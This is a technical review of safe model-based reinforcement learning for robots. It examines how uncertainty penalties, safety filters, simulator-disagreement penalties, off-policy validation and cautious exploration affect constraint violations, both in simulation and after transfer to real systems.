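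According to Wang, disagreement was highest in open areas with little training data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of them and into narrow gaps. Suppose one route crosses open floor, ends 2.0 metres from the goal and has a disagreement of 0.3. Another passes through a narrow gap beside a moving obstacle, ends 2.3 metres from the goal and has a disagreement of 0.1. The robot picks the route with the lower total of distance and weighted disagreement. With a weight of 1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so it takes the open route. With a weight of 5, they are 3.5 and 2.8, so it takes the route through the gap.

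### How much the collision figures prove

The rise from 26 to 34 per cent (52 to 68 collisions) is weak evidence that the penalty causes collisions. A test that treats the two sets of episodes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 17. A paired test could be more precise because the starting situations were the same, but the paired test Wang reports (p < 0.0001) compares the uncertainty penalty with the collision predictor. The figures much better support the more modest conclusion that the penalty did not reduce collisions by any useful amount.

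The starting collision rate of 26 per cent is also puzzling, because it matches none of the four models in the earlier comparison. Wang may have used the ensemble, the natural choice for measuring disagreement. But in that comparison, 38 per cent of the ensemble's episodes ended in a collision with no penalty, more than the 34 per cent with the strongest penalty. The ensemble also had only three members, so its disagreement was a rough estimate.

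The measurements show almost no relation between uncertainty and safety, although Wang describes the two as anti-correlated. The overall correlation between uncertainty and closeness to obstacles is slightly positive. It was negative only near moving obstacles, and very small there (−0.06). As a predictor of collisions, uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.60, a little better than guessing.

Given how Wang built the ensemble, a weak relation between its uncertainty and danger is unsurprising. According to the paper's appendix, the networks receive only the robot's position, heading and speeds, and the action. They receive no information about the obstacles, which are placed differently in each episode. Their disagreement can therefore indicate where the robot's motion is hard to predict, but almost nothing about where the obstacles are. This also casts doubt on Wang's explanation for the negative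 correlation, which is that moving obstacles become predictable once the robot has observed them.

The same appendix lists the collision predictor's inputs as the robot's state and action, again without the obstacles, so its AUROC of 0.97 is hard to explain. Either the description omits an input or something inflated the score. The fall to 14 per cent suggests that learning from recorded collisions can help, but another group would need to reproduce this result with a full description of the inputs.

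The distance signal is easier to interpret. It measures how close the predicted path comes to the obstacles' current positions, assuming that they stay still. The robot's future positions still come from the learned model, so a collision rate of 1 per cent means that the model predicted the robot's motion well enough to avoid nearly all obstacles. The planner had lacked a penalty for hitting them. Many tasks offer no such signal, because no sensor measures how close a container is to spilling or a tower is to collapsing.

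The study correlates the model's uncertainty with closeness to obstacles, but it averages prediction error over all kinds of situations, so it does not measure the error near obstacles. It therefore shows that uncertainty was a poor guide to danger in this arena, but not whether the model was confidently wrong near obstacles.

### Why penalties worked elsewhere

Wang limits the claim to tasks where the robot observes only part of its surroundings and the cost changes sharply, as it does on contact. Uncertainty has a better record in tasks with full observation. In *MOPO* (2020), agents that learned from fixed recordings did significantly better with an uncertainty penalty than without one, whether the penalty used predicted variance or disagreement. Lu, Ball and colleagues tested such penalties in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). For two simulated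 robots whose full state the model received, they compared the spread of an ensemble's predictions with the model's true error on recordings from unfamiliar policies. The rank correlation was about 0.8, where 1 means that both measures put the predictions in the same order. But both studies concern error and return, and an uncertainty estimate that tracks error accurately can still mark danger poorly.

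Partial observation and sharp costs cannot be the whole explanation. In the Car-Racing test by Ma and colleagues, the model received only images and the limit was zero skids, but CAP's penalty still reduced skidding. Wang did not test the uncertainty penalty in a fully observed arena or with a gradual cost. Wang's robustness tests vary the planner, the data and the task, but they check only whether prediction error affects reward.

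The other signals an agent combines with uncertainty may matter more. CAP adds uncertainty to a predicted cost, and UNISafe adds it to a classifier of known failures, while Wang's planner had no other warning of obstacles. In the block-pulling task in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, the arm failed in 28 per cent of runs with a filter based on uncertainty alone, 30 per cent with one based on known failures alone, and 20 per cent with UNISafe, which uses both. The comparison is not exact, because the uncertainty-only filter used a model trained only on successes, but it suggests that the two signals catch partly different failures. Wang never tested uncertainty together with distance or the collision predictor.

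Whether uncertainty marks danger also depends on the training data. If the data contain no failures, everything dangerous is unfamiliar, and uncertainty can reveal it. This was the case for Ward and colleagues' cable robot. In UNISafe's car experiments, penalising uncertainty also made the filter more accurate when the data contained few failures or none. If the data contain many failures, the networks' predictions for them tend to agree, so the warning has to come from the predicted cost. Wang's recordings included collisions, since the collision predictor learned from them.

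A third possible explanation is that only some hazards affect the motion the networks predict. A skid is part of a car's motion, and a gripper moves differently when it pulls on a stuck cable than on a loose one. An obstacle in Wang's arena doesn't affect the robot's motion until they touch, and then the episode ends. An ensemble that predicts only the robot's motion is therefore unlikely to detect the obstacle, however many members it has.

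### Testing a signal against real violations

Before using a risk signal, an engineer can check how well it predicts violations in recordings not used in training. Wang proposes rejecting any signal whose correlation with violations is below 0.3 or whose AUROC is below 0.65. Uncertainty in the navigation task falls below both cut-offs. These are rules of thumb that Wang did not test on other tasks, but the check takes little effort and would have exposed the problem before the robot drove.

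The engineer also needs to know how many violations the signal detects at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Suppose the signal is normally distributed, with the same spread before safe steps and before unsafe ones, and the threshold allows false alarms on 5 per cent of safe steps. A signal with an AUROC of 0.60 then detects about 10 per cent of violations, and one with 0.97 detects about 84 per cent. If only one step in 1,000 leads to a violation, even the better signal raises about 59 false alarms for each correct alarm.

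A warning is useful only while the robot can still act on it, so a test should check whether the signal rises early enough for the robot to stop or change course. Ward and colleagues' signal was high before the robot dropped the cable and normal again afterwards, so a test that labeled every moment after the drop as a failure would underrate it. Such labels would also give credit to other signals that rose too late.

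The test should also include plans that the planner selects, because a signal can pass on recorded data and be less reliable on plans that exploit the model. Lu and colleagues trained policies without a penalty, picked those whose return the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined steps in the simulator. For the HalfCheetah robot, the rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and the true error was 0.61 on these steps, down from 0.82 on ordinary recordings. For a hopping robot, it was 0.79 on both.

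A penalty that supplements a predicted cost is meant to cover the cost that the model fails to predict, so it is better judged against that gap than by its correlation with danger. Suppose a model correctly predicts 95 of 100 collisions with full confidence and misses the other five, about which it is uncertain. Its uncertainty would correlate poorly with collisions overall, and an engineer following Wang's rule might reject it as a penalty, but it would identify exactly the five collisions that the predicted cost misses.

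All of these tests need recorded violations, and a handful is too few. With thresholds set on successful runs, Ward and colleagues' signal detected 95 per cent of nine failures on average and correctly passed 88 per cent of seven normal runs. Even a signal that detected all nine failures could have a true miss rate as high as 28 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 30 failures and no misses, the upper limit would be about 10 per cent.

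A signal that passes testing may also stop working when conditions change. *Foresight* (2026) trains a failure detector on a world model's predictions instead of using uncertainty estimates, and its recordings are labelled only as successes or failures. It sets the alarm threshold using successful runs held out from training, and its limit on false alarms holds only if the robot later works under conditions like those in the recordings.

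## How do model errors become violations after transfer?

Transfer means running an agent in an environment whose dynamics differ from those it trained on. This adds a kind of model error that more data from the training environment cannot reduce. For example, a robot that has crossed a dry warehouse floor a million times can predict its stopping distance there to the centimetre, but on a wet floor it travels further than predicted after the same braking command.

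Disagreement within an ensemble may not reveal this error. Each network computes its prediction from the state and the action. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish the wet floor from a dry one, the networks receive the same inputs as before, so they make the same predictions and disagree by the same small amount. The estimated uncertainty therefore stays low even though the dynamics error has grown. Disagreement may rise once a skid has carried the robot into unfamiliar states, but the robot may then be unable to stop in time.

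### A slippery zone

Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* isolated this case in September 2026 with a simulated car steering around obstacles. The car's world model learned from 1,500 trajectories of images, actions and collision labels. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone, absent from the training data, that raised the car's speed by 50%. Inside the zone, the car moved further at each step than the model predicted, and the existing safety filters failed to prevent collisions.

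Nakamura and colleagues' original filter cannot adapt to a wrong model. UNISafe treats high disagreement as a failure, so it can react only if disagreement rises, but disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside. A third filter, ACoFi, adjusts its safety threshold when its value estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. But those estimates came from training inside the wrong model, and they stayed consistent for several steps after the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal illustrate the failure with a single run, which shows that it can happen but not how often. They give no return or total cost for it.

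Their own filter uses information that arrives only after the car has moved. At each step the world model predicts a latent state ẑₜ. The next camera image then arrives, and the network infers a latent state zₜ from it. The distance between the two is the observed prediction error,

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖.

The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius q. When the task policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and searches all latent states within that radius for the lowest safety value:

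V̄ = min{ V(z) : ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ q }.

The filter lets the action through if V̄, the lowest value within the radius, is above the safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.40. On a normal surface the errors are small and V̄ is 0.35, so the action goes through. In the slippery zone the errors grow, the radius widens, and V̄ drops to 0.05, so the filter takes over. In the illustrated run, the filter took over early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

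The radius is a quantile of the errors observed so far, and the filter adjusts which quantile it uses after each error. In the experiments with a robot arm, the target was for 20 per cent of errors to exceed the radius. Each error that did so raised the quantile by 4 percentage points, which tends to widen the radius, and each error within the radius lowered the quantile by 1 point. These adjustments balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap on the radius, calibrated on earlier runs, keeps the search out of latent states that correspond to nothing real. The radius starts at this cap because the filter has not yet observed any errors.

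### What the filter guarantees

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The first term is the target rate, the second comes from the cap, and the third allows for the time the filter needs to adapt. In a run of 170 steps, the error may exceed the radius in 40 per cent of them. The settings for the real arm were looser, and the same calculation gives 55 per cent, with a probability of at least 75 per cent.

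The theorem counts all steps equally, however dangerous they are, so all the underestimates could occur as the car skids towards an obstacle. It also assumes that the new run is statistically similar to the calibration runs, and a change in the dynamics can violate this assumption. If the slippery zone produces errors larger than the cap, the search may never reach the true state. Even when it does, the safety value of that state comes from the same wrong model, which assumes that the car will move at its normal speed from then on. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter only reacts to errors and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

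### The filter on robot arms

In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, Cao and Bansal created mismatches by changing the world model's time step or by feeding it old camera images. With these mismatches, their filter had the highest success rate and failed much less often than ACoFi or Nakamura and colleagues' filter, though more often than the overcautious UNISafe. With only the model's natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. It left more runs unfinished when the mismatches were added, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

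The real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Four filters were tested on replayed action sequences under three conditions, with 20 sequences that had failed and 20 that had succeeded in each, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the recorded motion jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still did. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one, a difference of at most ten runs because each condition had 20 failing sequences.

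None of the arm tests changed the physics, so the single car run is the only direct evidence about changed dynamics. For the arm tests, the paper reports successes, failures and unfinished runs but not return or accumulated cost, so the results cannot show whether the mismatches harmed safety more than performance.

### Disagreement between simulators

A designer can also prepare a policy for transfer during training in simulation, usually through domain randomisation. This method trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties, such as mass or motor strength, in the hope that the real robot resembles some of them. The cost limit then applies to the average cost across these versions.

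*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that meets the cost limit in simulation can exceed it on the real system, even if every simulator is nearly right. In the paper's example, with numbers added here, there are two actions. Each leads either to a state with a reward and a cost at every later step, or to a state with neither. In every simulator, action A leads to the costly state with a probability of 55 per cent and action B with 50 per cent. The real probabilities are 60 and 55 per cent, and the cost limit allows at most 55 per cent. Training picks A because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, but A exceeds the limit on the real system, where B would have met it. The simulators in this example are identical, so adding more of them would not help.

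SPiDR makes the agent more cautious where simulators disagree. At each training step, it passes the same state and action to n simulators with different physical properties, and replaces the cost with

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a).

Here v is the variance of the predicted next states, summed over the numbers that describe a state, and λ is a weight. If two simulators predict a car's position as 1.0 and 1.2 metres, the variance is 0.01, and a weight of 45 adds 0.45 to the cost of that step. The rest of the training is unchanged. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit.

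The guarantee has the same form as CAP's, but measures the simulator's error as a distance:

Jᶜ(π) ≤ Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + γ L W(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

Ê is the average over simulated runs, W is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of next states, and L is the most that the future cost can change per unit of distance. The agent cannot compute W without real data, so SPiDR uses λv instead. To justify this, As and colleagues assume that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators. Their bound on W still includes a term for the remaining mismatch, which does not shrink as n grows. L may be infinite if the future cost jumps at the moment of contact, as with WOMBET's bound.

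As and colleagues also compared SPiDR's penalty with the measured cost gap between training and test environments. The average penalty exceeded the gap in all six simulated tasks, though only slightly for a walking humanoid. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six, and ordinary domain randomisation underestimated the cost.

Several of these tests changed properties that the training simulators had held fixed. For example, the racing car trained in simulators without tyre forces, then drove in one that included them. SPiDR may cope with such changes because some states are sensitive to any change in the physics. When a cart had to swing up a pole, the simulators generally disagreed most when the pole was near upright, where a small difference determines which way it falls. This sensitivity causes both the danger and the disagreement, whereas in Wang's arena disagreement was a poor guide to obstacles.

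### Two real robots

As and colleagues then ran policies trained only in simulation on two real robots. A remote-controlled racing car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow speed commands, and it incurred a cost of 1 for every step in which a joint came too close to the end of its range. They ran five trials with the car and ten with the Go1.

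On both robots, domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of return in transfer to the real robot, so an engineer could not have told from return alone which policy was violating its constraint. On the car, SPiDR also earned the higher return, because the domain-randomisation policy drove too fast and often overshot the goal. The paper plots these results without stating the values, so the loss of return and the rise in cost cannot be compared numerically.

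RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe reinforcement learning, followed the commands in 12 per cent of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all its trials. The comparison is somewhat unfair because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomisation.

Simpler forms of caution worked less well. In simulation, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe for the car. On the real car, training with a stricter cost limit reduced the cost but did not bring it within the real limit. Even a training limit of zero was not enough, partly because the training algorithm never reached zero cost.

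SPiDR's results also depend on the weight λ. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a high value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run can be safe without any real data if the initial λ is high enough, but also getting a good return requires trials on the real robot.

### Testing a policy before it acts

SPiDR does not check whether a particular policy is safe in a particular real environment. Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose a test for this, Dejavu, in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Dejavu requires a safe policy π already running in the real environment. A simulator produces a candidate π′ to replace π, and Dejavu estimates the real cost of π′ from recordings of π.

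It does so by weighting each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the same actions:

X = Σₜ γᵗ ρₜ cₜ, where ρₜ = Πᵢ≤ₜ π′(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Suppose the current policy takes a narrow route in 20 per cent of runs, at an average cost of 10, and a wide route in the rest, at a cost of 1. Its average cost is 2.8. The candidate policy would take the narrow route in 40 per cent of runs. We can calculate its average cost without running it by reweighting the current policy's recorded runs. Narrow-route runs get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and wide-route runs get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the candidate's average cost is exactly 0.2 × 2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 4.6.

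Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on the average of X and deploys a candidate only if the bound is within the cost limit. The bound stays valid however often the system checks it as recordings arrive. The calculation does not use the simulator, so simulator errors cannot make an unsafe candidate look safe. A poor simulator only produces candidates that need more data to pass or that never pass.

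If every test has the same chance of error, a robot that receives new policies for years will eventually accept an unsafe one. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total chance of error among the policies it deploys, starting with a half, a sixth and a twelfth, and carries some of it forward after each successful test. In the experiments, the chance that any deployed policy would ever have an expected cost above the limit was at most 10 per cent, including 2.5 per cent for a mistake about the initial policy. The guarantee covers only the expected cost and assumes that the real dynamics never change, so it would no longer hold if, for example, the floor became wet.

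A product of many ratios can become very large, so Dejavu caps it at about 2.7. The proof also assumes that the product never reaches this cap, because capping makes the test underestimate the candidate's cost, but in the experiments the product did reach it. Tangri and Calliess report that, on average, 80, 92 and 98 per cent of the total weight remained after capping in the three tasks. If 80 per cent remained at every step of the first task, their formula would allow the test to underestimate the cost by up to 20, when the limit was 5. The actual bias was probably much smaller, but the stated 10 per cent does not strictly apply.

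The "real" environments in this study were also simulations, with differences from the training simulators such as stronger motors. In 20 runs per task, Dejavu kept the share of unsafe deployments within its guarantee and earned more return than SPiDR, which also stayed safe. CPO, an algorithm that trains directly in the target environment, earned the most return but often deployed policies that broke the limit. The paper plots return and cost over each method's deployments but doesn't tabulate how much either changed when a policy left the simulator. Dejavu also needed a lot of data from the target environment. On the running task it used 9.57 million steps, which would take a robot making 50 decisions a second about 53 hours. SPiDR used target-environment data only in the trials that set its penalty weight.

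### Fine-tuning in the new environment

The agent can also keep learning after transfer, so that its model adapts to the new conditions. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) does this with an agent based on SafeDreamer. The agent first learns a world model and a safe policy from recordings. In the new environment, it keeps that policy unchanged and trains a second one. At every step it gets an action from each policy and is more likely to choose the action with the higher estimated return and lower estimated cost.

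FOSP controlled a real robot arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. FOSP had learned from 200 recorded runs, 50 of which included a collision. Later tasks changed the obstacles' shape, their number or the target's shape. The table gives the results of 20 tests per task.

| Unseen task | Success before fine-tuning | Success after | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
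| 1 | 40% | 65% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 20% |

After fine-tuning, violations across the three tasks fell from 32 to 14 in 60 tests, and successes rose from 18 to 35. The starting figures were measured after the scene changed, so the comparison shows the improvement from fine-tuning but not how much the change itself reduced success or safety. The arm still collided in 40 to 45 per cent of runs while it was learning. Only the objects around the arm had changed, not its mechanics, so the model may have failed to recognise the new obstacles as dangerous rather than mispredicted the arm's motion.

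Cao and colleagues report return and cost for five simulated tasks in which the agent learned first from recordings and then from its own experience of the same task. On the harder Goal task with a simple Point robot, fine-tuning raised the return from 8.1 to 13.5 and reduced the cost from 7.5 to 0.23. On the easier one, the return rose from 18.7 to 21.5 and the cost fell from 1.4 to 0.2. The cost changed proportionally much more than the return on both tasks. The recordings also had to be balanced. Training on mostly safe recordings produced a policy that earned high returns but often violated the constraint, while training on mostly unsafe ones produced a policy that was too cautious. The researchers attribute both problems to the model's inaccurate cost predictions.

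### Finding the cause of a violation

A robot that exceeds its cost limit after transfer may need new training data, a better cost output or a more restrained planner, depending on what went wrong. Four measurements can show which of these it needs, if the robot records its observations, executed actions and real costs. The measurements apply only when the planner had rated its plans as safe.

To compare imagined and realised cost, the engineer has the model predict what the same policy will do from each starting state of the real runs, over the same number of steps. The cost gap is the difference between the predicted cost and the real one. If the starting states were different, part of that difference might only reflect easier starts.

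An engineer can **replay the executed actions** in the model and compare the predicted path with the recorded one. The actions must be the recorded ones because the policy may choose different actions inside the model, where it receives different states. Any remaining difference between the paths comes from errors in the predicted dynamics or randomness in the environment.

**Testing the cost output on real states** means giving it latent states inferred from the recorded observations, without any prediction. If it still misses the cost, better dynamics will not help. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* uses the same logic on a simulated self-driving car, applying the same read-out to latent states inferred from observations and to imagined ones. The read-out lost information about obstacles only on the imagined states, so the fault lay in the predicted dynamics. Ensemble disagreement did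 not reveal the loss, and its AUROC for detecting obstacles was 0.52.

These three measurements divide the cost gap into parts. Let C be the realised cost, C₁ the cost output's total on the real states, C₂ the predicted cost of the executed actions, and Ĉ the imagined cost. Then

C − Ĉ = (C − C₁) + (C₁ − C₂) + (C₂ − Ĉ).

The first part comes from the cost output, the second from mispredicted states, and the third from the policy acting differently inside the model. This division is cruder than Shmueli and Shperberg's, which works step by step, but it needs only recorded runs and the model. The engineer should also look at individual runs, because errors can cancel in the totals.

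A large second part may mean that the dynamics have changed or that the planner is exploiting the model. The engineer can tell these apart by measuring the cost gap of a policy not optimised in the model, such as one that imitates a human driver.

The following numbers are invented. A delivery robot with a cost limit of 5 per run moves to a new warehouse, and the engineer averages the results over 100 runs. Each of the three columns shows a different possible cause of the same violation.

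| Invented measurement | Changed dynamics | Faulty cost output | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised cost, C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cost output on real states, C₁ | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Predicted cost of executed actions, C₂ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Imagined cost, Ĉ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Position error in the replay | 30 cm | 3 cm | 30 cm |
| Cost gap of the unoptimised policy | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The cost gap is 8 in every column. With a faulty cost output, it divides into 7 + 0 + 1. The model predicts the robot's path well but not which parts of it are dangerous, perhaps because the new warehouse marks its hazards in another colour. The robot needs new cost labels.

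In the other two columns, the gap divides into 0 + 7 + 1, so the cost output works but the model mispredicts the path. If the unoptimised policy also has a gap of 7, the model is wrong about ordinary driving. To check whether the floor is responsible, the engineer can replay old recordings of the same manoeuvres. If the model predicts those well and the new ones badly, the dynamics have changed. If it predicts both badly, it never learned the manoeuvre, and the move only revealed an existing error.

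If the unoptimised policy has a gap of only 1, the model is mostly right about ordinary driving and wrong about the plans the robot chose, which suggests exploitation. But an optimised policy also tends to drive faster and closer to hazards, where the same slippery floor causes more violations, so the unoptimised policy should drive at a similar speed and distance from the hazards. If that is not possible, the engineer can compare the two policies' position errors in the replay. An error of 30 centimetres for both would suggest that the floor changed and that the optimised policy had more violations because it drove faster and closer to the hazards. An error of 30 centimetres for the optimised policy and 3 for the unoptimised one would be better evidence of exploitation.

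The number of runs limits the precision of these measurements. If the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 10, an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 1, which is small enough to distinguish a gap of 7 from a gap of 1, but not from a gap of 6.

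## How can a model learn about danger without causing harm?

Researchers have tried three ways to teach a model about collisions without making a real robot seek them out. They generate failures in a simulator, let the real robot explore with a safe policy as a backup, or give more weight to the few dangerous examples they already have. The evidence for improved predictions is strongest for simulated failures. Cautious exploration has kept real and simulated robots within their cost limits while they learned, but the experiments measured return and cost, not the model's error near hazards. Reweighting takes the least effort of the three, and its measured effects have been small.

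### Failures made in a simulator

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, first measured how well existing video models predict an object's motion when a robot arm touches it. They gave five models a starting image and the robot's actions, then tracked points on the object through 16 predicted frames, or about a second. About half of the 1,200 simulated test clips involved a failure. Predicting no motion gave an average error of 9.38 pixels. The best model's error was 8.40 pixels, only 10 per cent lower, and two models did slightly worse than predicting no motion.

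The researchers produced failures by taking successful simulated grasps and shifting the gripper, rotating it or changing when it closed. Their dataset, Reforge, has 62,125 simulated trajectories with 96 objects, and 13,577 of the trajectories involve a failure. They continued training three of the models on 25,600 short segments, 45 per cent of them related to failures. They also recorded 300 failures on a real robot arm and kept these for testing.

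The added training reduced the object error by about a quarter for two models, from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels for Cosmos3 Nano and from 9.60 to 7.12 for LingBot-VA. DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.81, even though its predictions of the gripper improved.

Much of the improvement did not depend on failures. Cosmos3 Nano's error fell by 17 per cent on clips with a failure and by 34 per cent on the others, so training on the simulator's scenes probably helped in general. A fairer test of the failures' effect keeps the amount of training data fixed and changes the mixture. The table gives Cosmos3 Nano's object error in pixels after short training runs on 1,536 segments.

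| Training data | Failed grasp, gripper closed | Failed grasp, gripper open | Object held | All test clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.05 | 7.98 | 11.79 | 9.07 |
| Successful holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 | 7.70 |
| Half holding, half closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Half holding, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 | 7.25 |

Training only on successes made the model slightly worse at predicting grasps in which the gripper closed without securing the object. Replacing half of the successes with such failures reduced this error by 18 per cent but increased the error for held objects by 3 per cent. This supports the coverage explanation, as CureWM's altered demonstrations did.

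Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model could distinguish the effects of two actions, which a planner needs it to do. They used 100 pairs of clips that started from the same image but had different outcomes because the robot acted differently. In one pair, a marker slipped from the gripper in one clip and rose with it in the other. For each pair, they compared the difference between the two predicted videos with the difference between the two recorded ones. Before the added training, Cosmos3 Nano's error was 7.35, worse than the 6.06 for predicting no difference. After the training, it was 4.34.

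The evidence from real video is weaker. The researchers lacked exact object positions, so they compared whole images using PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels (higher is better). On real failures, Cosmos3 Nano's score rose from 20.80 to 21.31. But in the short training runs, simulated successes alone raised it to 21.23, and replacing half of them with closed-gripper failures raised it only to 21.37. About three quarters of the gain to 21.37 therefore required no simulated failures. Whole-image scores also depend mostly on the background and the robot, so they could fail to reflect an important change in how a small object moves.

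A simulator can be wrong about contact, and a model trained on it will learn the same mistake. If the simulated fingers have too much friction, the model may learn that a weak grip holds. More trajectories from the same simulator would make the model more confident, and the networks of an ensemble would agree on the wrong answer. Cosmos3 Nano's error also fell from 9.86 to 6.67 pixels on nine objects missing from its training data, but the same simulator moved those objects too. Replaying the real robot's actions in the simulator and comparing where the objects end up would be a more direct check. Domain randomisation of friction and stiffness would also help.

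This approach avoids real crashes, but it requires building a simulation and takes computing time, in this case on eight high-end graphics processors. The study did not use the improved models for planning, so it does not show whether they would help a robot commit fewer violations.

### A safe policy in reserve

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the robot collect data in the real environment. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a policy that is safe but overcautious, such as one that takes a wide route around every obstacle. A second policy explores. Before each of its actions, the agent predicts the total cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy for the rest of the episode. It executes the action only if

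Cₜ + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

Cₜ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, d is the cost limit, and Q is a cautious estimate of the cost still to come:

Q(s, a) = Ê[ Σₖ γᵏ ( c(sₖ, aₖ) + λ u(sₖ, aₖ) ) ].

The sum starts with the proposed action and continues with the safe policy's actions. As in CAP, u is the model's uncertainty and λ is a weight. If the sum reaches the limit, the safe policy acts instead.

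Suppose the cost limit is 5, the robot has already incurred a cost of 2, and discounting is negligible. One action crosses familiar ground, with a predicted future cost of 1 and a penalty of 1. The total is 4, so the robot takes the action. Another action has the same predicted cost but crosses unfamiliar ground, so its penalty is 3. The total is 6, so the safe policy takes over. The model only has to correctly predict one new action followed by the safe policy's behaviour, not the whole exploratory plan.

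The exploring policy trains inside the model and receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Uncertainty also raises a plan's estimated cost, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar situations whose worst predicted cost is within the allowed limit. An imagined rollout ends where the safe policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would get from there. This encourages the agent to find routes that avoid the takeover. When Wendl and colleagues removed this rule, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks.

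### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also bound how much return the agent loses while it learns. The proof has four main assumptions:

- The starting policy is safe under every version of the dynamics that fits the initial knowledge.
- The model's uncertainty range always contains the true dynamics.
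- The dynamics, reward and cost change gradually with the state and action, at known maximum rates.
- The environment's randomness follows a normal distribution.

The theorem also requires a very large penalty. Its weight is

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) β/σ,

where C is at least the largest cost of a step, n is the number of values that describe a state, β scales the uncertainty to the required confidence, and σ is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 3 to the cost of every step.

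The experiments therefore do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers estimated uncertainty from ensemble disagreement, which may miss errors that the networks share. In the Goal task, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard instead of changing gradually. The researchers also tried several penalty weights on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. Higher weights kept the agent within the limit more reliably but reduced its return.

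In five simulated tasks, SOOPER learned under different dynamics from those in which the safe policy had trained. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and its return on each matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. It also stayed within the limits when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1.

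SOOPER then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a policy from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the starting policy's reward while its average cost stayed within the limit. SOOPER also safely improved a policy trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of real driving.

The data SOOPER collects can show how the car brakes and turns near a tyre, but the safe policy is supposed to take over before the car incurs any significant cost from a collision. The model may therefore learn the approach to a hazard much better than the impact. For many tasks that is enough, since an agent that correctly predicts its stopping distance does not need to know how a tyre bounces. However, SOOPER cannot explore with a limit of zero. Neither cost nor uncertainty can be negative, so the total is never below zero and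 the safe policy always acts.

### Exploration that starts with less

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) describes CERL, which becomes more cautious as it approaches the limit instead of switching to another policy. It samples several models that plausibly fit the data and uses the highest cost that any of them predicts, Ĵᶜ. In essence, it maximises

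Jʳ + η log( d − Ĵᶜ ),

where η is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the predicted cost approaches the limit. The price of a little extra cost is η/(d − Ĵᶜ), so with η = 1 it is 0.1 when the margin is 10, and 10 when the margin is 0.1. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit.

CERL learned three camera-based navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. It stayed within the limit throughout training, while LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to bring their cost down to it. CERL's final return was slightly below LAMBDA's on one task. A formal guarantee requires a safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and unbiased estimates of how each change to the policy affects return and cost. As and colleagues concede that these conditions are so hard to meet in realistic settings that a guarantee is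 practically impossible. The barrier also depends on imagined cost, so the margin looks large if every sampled model misses a hazard.

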